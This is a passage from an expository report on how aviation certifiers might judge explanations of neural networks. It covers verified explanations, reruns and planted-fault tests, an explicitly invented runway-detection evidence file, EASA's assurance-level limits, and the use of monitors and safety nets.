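All the tests so far sample a model's behaviour. A formally verified explanation comes with a mathematical proof that covers every possible change of a certain kind. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, divide the pixels of an image x into an explanation A and a remainder B, such that

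if every pixel in B changes by at most ε and the pixels in A stay fixed, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

where x′ is the changed image. The limit ε might be 5% of the brightness range, and δ might be half a metre in an estimate of an aircraft's position.

The program starts with an empty B and goes through the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, it uses a verification tool to check whether the output could move by more than δ if this pixel and all those already in B changed together. If the tool proves this is impossible, the program adds the pixel to B. Otherwise it adds the pixel to A, and the tool can often supply an altered image in which the output moves by more than δ.

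The guarantee holds if every proof the tool reports is valid. If the tool also finds every proof that exists, no pixel can be removed from A without losing the guarantee. A smaller explanation may still exist, because the result depends on the order in which the pixels are checked. For handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels when the pixels that seemed to matter least were checked first, compared with 294 for a random order.

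Older methods do not come close to this guarantee. Anchors, which looks for parts of an image that are almost sufficient to determine the model's answer, takes 13 to 26 seconds per image. When the researchers kept the parts it marked and replaced the rest with each of 1,000 other pictures, the model gave the same answer every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs.

The proof takes much longer. These are average times for one explanation, with ε at 3%:

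| Task and network | Image size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a taxiway, small fully connected network | 27 × 54 | 2 minutes |
| Position on a taxiway, convolutional network | 27 × 54 | 2 hours 27 minutes |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 32 × 32, colour | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| Traffic signs, network with about 106,000 ReLU units, faster but incomplete tool | 32 × 32, colour | 2 hours 26 minutes |

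The incomplete tool sometimes fails to find a proof that exists. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain more pixels than necessary.

The taxiway network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline using a camera on the wing. Its verified explanations mostly contained the centreline and the more distant line at the taxiway's edge, and sometimes an empty area at the bottom of the picture, where the absence of a line is also informative. The researchers suggest that, with ε at 5%, a modest change in brightness due to weather would not endanger taxiing. This does not follow from the guarantee, because it assumes that the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, and a change in the weather alters those pixels too.

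The choice of ε matters just as much. At an ε of 1%, the explanation for one picture of a zero needed no pixels, because no change that small could alter the answer. With a very large ε, the explanation may include nearly every pixel. Switching off a work light can change the pavement's brightness by far more than 5%, so a proof at 5% would not show that a detector ignores the glow. The applicant would need a proof with a larger ε for the lit area, and such a proof may not exist even if the detector hardly uses that area.

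In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) made the method faster by checking pixels in batches and splitting a batch only if the proof fails. This and other changes cut the time by 90% on handwritten digits, and checking pixels in a better order made the explanations for traffic signs 38% smaller.

Verified explanations are still far from practical for the runway network that Valentin and colleagues examined, which takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. Verification took about six seconds per pixel on the convolutional taxiway network. At that rate, one runway image would take about three and a half days, or about eight hours if the 90% saving carried over. Each check would probably take longer, though, because the runway network is larger.

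## What a certifier can verify

Nobody can yet prove that an explanation of a full-size runway network is correct, so a certifier has to rely on weaker checks. The certifier can check that the applicant did the work as documented, that someone else gets the same results, and that the explanation is true of the model. An explanation can pass the first two checks and still be wrong about the model.

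### Records, results and truth

Checking records is closest to what authorities already do with conventional software. The certifier reads the plans, interviews the engineers and follows a few items from beginning to end. EASA expects organisations to let both the approving authority and their own staff audit their safety-related AI systems in this way. Dated records matter a great deal for explanations because they can show whether the engineers listed the forbidden features before they saw any heat maps.

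The records should also cover the explanations the applicant left out. One common method generates artificial images that strongly activate some part of a network. Cima and colleagues warn that different settings can produce fairly different images, and that papers usually present the ones easiest to interpret. A certifier can ask for a log of every run and compare it with the images in the file.

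The certifier or a laboratory checks the results by rerunning a sample of the applicant's calculations, which requires the weights, images, code and settings. Suppose the file contains 6,000 heat maps. If the certifier recomputes 60 chosen at random and all 60 match, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the maps are wrong, because if 5% were wrong, the chance of 60 matches would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 0.05. Sampled SHAP values will differ slightly on a second run, so the applicant should state in advance how much difference is acceptable.

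A certifier can catch mixed-up model versions and miscopied results by repeating a run, but the repeat will reproduce any error in the method. For example, the edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues compared with heat maps would give identical pictures on every run, even though its output doesn't depend on the model.

To check whether an explanation is true, someone must compare it with the model's behaviour using tests the applicant did not design. An independent laboratory might choose new images, edit them with different software, or plant faults in copies of the model and see whether the applicant's search finds them.

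In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA asks what an authority can review directly and what may need independent assessment. It leaves the question open, and the answer probably differs between claims in the same file.

### An invented explainability file

The camera system from the earlier example locates a runway by its four corners. The applicant submits a file with the nine claims below. The claims and figures are invented.

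| Claim in the file | How a certifier can check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team listed the permitted features before anyone computed an explanation. | Review | Whether somebody looked at heat maps without recording it |
| 2. The explanations describe the converted network that will fly. | Re-running | Whether the aircraft's camera software alters the images first |
| 3. Over 6,000 test images, 85% of the attribution lies on the runway. | Re-running | Whether attribution shows what the network uses |
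| 4. Two specialists named 40 groups of heat maps and agreed on 36. | Review | Whether the names are right |
| 5. Painting out the approach lights moves the corners by 0.4 pixels on average. Painting out a random area of the same size moves them by 0.3. | Re-running, then independent test | The effect in conditions that nobody tested |
| 6. The search finds at least 90% of features that move a corner by five pixels or more. | Independent test | Kinds of feature that nobody planted |
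| 7. The network locates the runway by its long edges and threshold markings. | Independent test, in part | Whatever else it uses |
| 8. Every runway in the operational design domain has visible threshold markings. | Review of airport records | Wear, rubber and snow since the last inspection |
| 9. The network depends on no unwanted feature. | Not at all | Every feature that nobody tested |

Claim 5 shows why re-running a calculation may not be enough. Suppose a laboratory repeats the calculation and also gets 0.4 pixels. The certifier then arranges for an airport to switch off its approach lights on every second approach at dusk, and the corners move by 3.1 pixels when the lights are off. The applicant's editing program had left a faint halo around each lamp, which the network was still using, so the 0.4 figure was correct for the edited images but understated the effect of switching off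 the lights.

Testing the detection rate in claim 6 requires planted faults, and the search has to find all 29 of them to support the claim. If it finds 27, the result supports a detection rate of only about 80%, and the applicant has to lower the claim or improve the search.

Claim 7 combines a statement that a laboratory can test with one that it cannot. The laboratory can move the left edge of the runway ten pixels sideways and see whether the two left corners follow. If the corners move only six pixels, something else is also affecting their position. But readers will also take the claim to mean that the network uses only the edges and markings, which is close to claim 9. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The applicant could meet this definition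 by writing that moving an edge by ten pixels moves the corners by nine to eleven pixels in 95% of test images.

Claim 4 depends partly on who or what suggested the names. If a second neural network suggested them, an EASA rule for AI-based tools may apply. Under this rule, an organisation might not need to qualify a tool (show formally that it does its job) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If it relies on the output without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The specialists could therefore check all 40 names themselves, or check a few and qualify the naming program. The same choice would arise for an AI program that edits test images.

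Testing cannot confirm claim 9, so the applicant should replace it with a list of the features tested and the limits of each test.

### Whether learning assurance already explains the model

Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an authority could assess a system with a proper understanding of its design if an explanation described the model's behaviour precisely, clearly and correctly. However, they found no guarantee that anyone could produce such explanations, and no concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct. They suggested reconstructing a causal model or developing measures of confidence in an explanation, and noted that a sufficiently complete causal model could replace the network. They listed two questions as open challenges: how far certification needs explainability, and when an explanation is acceptable.

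Intervention tests and planted faults partly answer this objection for individual claims, such as the effect of the approach lights, but it still holds for an explanation presented as complete.

In a report from the same year, reissued in 2024, Cima and colleagues were more optimistic because they counted more things as an explanation. The weights of any deterministic network are a complete explanation of it, but people cannot follow them. Cima and colleagues therefore used learning assurance as a different account of the whole system, one that people can follow. A pilot can review the images, and a machine-learning specialist can review the training process and the statistical argument that the model will generalise. This account explains why the system should work and how often it may fail.

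Cima and colleagues then compared this with what aviation knows about people. Nobody can fully explain how a pilot's brain reaches a complex decision. Authorities rely on training, checklists, and long experience showing that people usually cope with situations outside their training or can at least explain their thinking. Cima and colleagues concluded that learning assurance provides a stronger explanation of the whole system than anyone has for complex human decisions.

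Comparing a network to a pilot is fair in some respects. An engineer can test a network on a million images, which nobody can do with a pilot. But every aircraft in a fleet carries the same weights, so a network that misreads glare may fail on every flight that meets that glare. Pilots differ from one another, and one with the same weakness endangers one flight at a time. An examiner can also ask the pilot what went wrong.

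A more serious difficulty is that this kind of explanation covers why the model should be correct but not how it reaches its outputs. The two taxiway detectors both scored 96%, one by recognising objects and the other by the glow of work lights. If they had come from two training runs on the same data, the images, the documented process and the statistical bounds would be identical. A certifier who had only the learning assurance could not tell which detector the applicant was submitting.

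Cima and colleagues offer a partial answer through an often-told story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day. If the developers had listed time of day as an operating condition, they would have had to collect images with and without tanks at every hour, and time of day would no longer have indicated whether a tank was present. This works only for conditions that somebody thinks to list. The report calls incomplete specification of the operating conditions one of the most common pitfalls in practice and recommends explanation methods as an additional check on the data.

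They propose modeling that check on a statistical test. The certifier assumes that the model uses the data in a way that does not fit its operating conditions, and the applicant gathers evidence until the certifier can reject that assumption. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the applicant. But a model can use data wrongly in countless ways, and each test rules out only one or a few. For example, good results for lights and taxiways do not rule out that the model depends on the horizon.

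They also warn that applying explanation methods blindly may give people unjustified confidence in the system. In practice, their position is fairly close to that of Delseny and colleagues, who also see a use for explanations but distrust them as proof. The two groups differ mainly over whether to call the assurance evidence an "explanation". The name a certifier uses matters because an applicant could otherwise submit the same evidence twice, once for learning assurance and once for explainability.

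### Validated performance before explanation

Several writers on medicine would ask for better tests instead. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London holds that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verified accuracy can matter more than explainability. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reliably support decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation inside and outside the hospital that developed the model, and advised against requiring explainability. Durand and colleagues take much the same view of aircraft.

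The comparison with medicines is strongest when a model is validated in a trial. In a drug trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so they can measure its effect. A held-out test set only measures how well a model predicts past records. The pneumonia models passed such tests although they rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. A trial that used their advice to decide whom to send home could have exposed the fault, but only by putting those patients in danger. Doctors found the fault without a trial, by reading the asthma rule.

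The extent to which testing can replace explanation also depends on how rare failures must be. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur on less than a proportion p of approaches, an applicant needs about 3/p approaches without a failure.

| Severity in Durand and colleagues' example | Limit per approach | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
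| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

An applicant could assemble 30,000 approaches from recorded flights, but not 3 billion, so judging the model by its performance is realistic for the less severe failures. The recorded approaches must still resemble those in service, and an explanation can help decide which similarities matter. For example, if the network relies on runway threshold markings, the sample should include worn and snow-covered ones.

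Performance figures are also of limited use after an accident. Delseny and colleagues note that investigators of a fully autonomous system would need to find the root cause of the failure and its scope, meaning the other circumstances in which it could happen. The scope is hard to find because it results from what the learning algorithm did inside the model. Suppose a runway network fails on a wet runway beside a parallel taxiway. The authority might stop the network's use at certain airports if the taxiway caused the failure, or everywhere in the rain if reflections from the wet runway did. It would also want evidence that the repair works. The network's overall failure rate would not help with these decisions.

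Delseny and colleagues ask for less explanation where a human operator can take over. An operator with a few seconds to act needs to know what the system does, what its limits are and what actions they can take. An explanation of the model's internal logic could slow them down. This argument concerns operational explainability, so it does not settle what the certifier should see beforehand.

### Explanation as inspection

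Vinuesa and colleagues argue that performance alone should not be enough. They compare explanation to structural inspection, because an explanation shows why a model behaves as it does as well as how well it did in past tests. They want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding" by adding explanations to the performance evidence. They concede that a perfect model would not need explanations, but they consider such a model utopian.

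Under one proposal, engineers would compare explanations with known physical laws and relationships, track how the explanations change under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

For a runway network, geometry could take the place of the physical laws. If the whole image shifts by ten pixels, the predicted corners and the regions that the explanation marks should shift by ten pixels too. To test unusual conditions, an engineer could add haze step by step. If the marked region jumps from the runway to a nearby road while the predicted corners hardly move, the network may be about to fail even though its accuracy is still good.

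Inconsistent explanations are a less dependable warning, because an unstable explanation method can also produce them. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves caution that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation.

The comparison with inspection is useful because engineers measure how good their inspections are. Before they rely on an ultrasonic probe, they try it on parts with known cracks. A common criterion in aerospace is a 90% chance of detecting a crack of a given size, shown with 95% confidence. Detecting 29 out of 29 planted faults would meet the same standard.

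Inspectors know what a crack is and roughly where stress will produce one, but a network's unwanted dependence could involve a lamp, the colour of the grass or the program that shrinks the images. After a good inspection, an engineer can state that a part has no crack longer than two millimetres near a certain hole, within the known reliability of the probe. An applicant can make a similar statement about a network's dependence on approach lights, but not about its unwanted dependences in general.

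### Explanation inside a safety case

A certifier may also judge an explanation as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee and colleagues describe the components of a safety case as claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

For the runway system, the main claim might be that low sun does not cause a position error of more than 15 metres without a warning. Three smaller claims could support it:

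- The network locates the runway by its edges and markings, and errs when glare hides them.
- The input monitor detects glare that is strong enough to hide them.
- The display removes the position within one second of the monitor's alert.

The applicant would support the first claim with intervention tests, the second with tests of the monitor, and the third with ordinary software tests. If a laboratory later finds that the network also uses the approach lights, the certifier can see which claim is no longer supported. The network might also make errors when the lights are off, which the glare monitor would not detect.

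In 2020, Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli proposed a reusable argument of this sort to support the claim that a machine-learning model is interpretable enough for its intended setting. In 2022, Yan Jia, Habli and colleagues applied explanation methods to a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off a ventilator, and showed where the results could fit into a safety case. They concluded that the methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety.

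Lee and colleagues are more cautious about large networks. They list causal arguments and evidence about mechanisms among the things a safety case may contain. But they write that arguments which rely on understanding each component cannot fully apply, because people cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms. They mainly have generative AI in mind, where an outside supplier may change the model after approval. A frozen runway network avoids unannounced changes, but its internal mechanisms may still be hard to interpret.

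One proposal is for a government body or accredited third party to check that a safety case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. These are mostly checks on records. A complete and consistent case could still rest on ten carefully chosen heat maps, so somebody also has to test the explanation itself. The safety case lets the certifier see how much of the argument depends on the explanation. If the argument holds without it, the certifier can accept weaker evidence for the explanation.

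### Keeping opaque models away from critical functions

EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the black box far enough to meet all its objectives, so it first limits where they may use machine learning. For supervised learning in aircraft, it will initially accept only software and hardware items at development assurance levels C and D, which excludes the two highest levels, A and B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, it will accept only level D. EASA set these limits because there is little operational experience with the guidance and because it does not yet have accepted ways to comply with some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

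In Durand and colleagues' example, EASA could therefore consider a network for detecting the runway, which is a level C function. It would not initially accept one whose errors could cause a wrong latitude or pitch angle. EASA also rules out reducing the assurance level of items within the machine-learning part of a system, which designers of conventional equipment can sometimes do by having independent items check each other.

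The limit fits what testing can practically show quite well, since it excludes functions that would require tens of millions of failure-free approaches. It also restricts the harm a wrong explanation can cause, though a major failure at level C can still injure people. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have already shown that machine learning can fit conventional development assurance up to level C in a few applications, such as classifying runway signs.

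### Protection around the model

EASA's second response is to add protection. Under objective SRM-01, the applicant decides whether it has covered explainability and learning assurance well enough or needs a layer of protection for the remaining risk. EASA considers this layer more likely to be necessary when the function is more critical or the system has more authority. Under SRM-02, the applicant provides the protection, which might monitor the network's output, disable the network when the output looks wrong, and switch to a conventional backup. In some cases, the protection might include a way for the user to switch the function off.

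A gap in the explanation does not automatically lead to refusal. EASA lets the applicant compensate for part of the gap with protective measures, but does not allow this for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics assessment.

A monitor's value depends on how independent its failures are of the network's. Suppose the network misplaces the runway by a dangerous margin on one approach in 10,000, and a monitor that compares the result with satellite positioning misses one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error goes unnoticed on one approach in ten million.

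Now suppose the monitor is a second camera program, and it and the network both rely on the approach lights. If misleading lights cause 5% of the network's errors, and the monitor misses all of those, a dangerous error goes unnoticed on about one approach in 200,000, about fifty times as often as before, even though each program performs just as well when tested alone. If an explanation revealed that both programs rely on the lights, the applicant would know not to multiply the two failure rates. EASA notes that the applicant may have to set requirements for independence. Protection such as a monitor therefore reduces the need for explanation but does not remove it.

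### Safety nets

For some systems, an applicant can avoid the problem by checking every input. Christensen and colleagues do this for two systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, using the collision-avoidance networks described earlier, which replace a large table of advisories. They pair the networks with a smaller table of corrections and call the combination a safety net.

| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
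|---|---|---|
| Grid points in all | about 2.2 million | about 36 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections in the smaller table | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

An uncompressed table for the full collision-avoidance system would need at least 4,096 MiB, while a recent flight management computer has about 512 MiB. The compressed versions would fit. A less accurate network makes the table of corrections larger, but the combined output stays correct at every grid point.

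A certifier could verify this by re-running the comparison for every grid point. The repeat run would also show whether the result is true, because the original table is the specification. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives for learning assurance and implementation. For example, EASA asks for a limit on the gap between performance in development and in operation, and here the gap is zero at every grid point. A certifier can rule out a residual bias at those points without an explanation of the networks, because the corrections would already include any departure from the table.

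The guarantee does not cover the space between grid points. Suppose the grid has entries for distances of 1,000 and 1,500 feet. The system treats an aircraft at 1,240 feet as if it were at 1,000, and one at 1,260 feet as if it were at 1,500. The two could receive different advisories, and the check does not show that either advisory suits the actual distance. An earlier version by another team used formal verification to cover whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. "Correct" means that the output agrees with the table, so the safety net reproduces any bad advice in the table.

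The method would also need far more grid points in a real product. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full standard for the turning system would require about 1.2 billion for each part of the system, compared with the 53,792 they used. Nobody can list all the possible inputs to a runway network, so an applicant with one has to rely on a monitor and a backup instead.

### Whether an approval has turned on an explanation

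Explainability has been a formal condition in European certification projects since 2022. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, EASA reported that applicants in recent projects had proposed to include neural networks. It found that existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability or the ethics assessment, so it required applicants to show compliance with every applicable objective in Issue 01 of its concept paper. EASA later wrote that its first two concept papers were already being applied to certification projects through such conditions.

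Neither document reports that EASA granted or refused an approval because of an explanation, but applicants usually keep their certification evidence confidential, so this could happen without the public learning of it. The 2022 condition refers to the early wording of the objectives, which only required an applicant to specify the explanations it would provide. A certifier could have checked much of that specification by reading the file.
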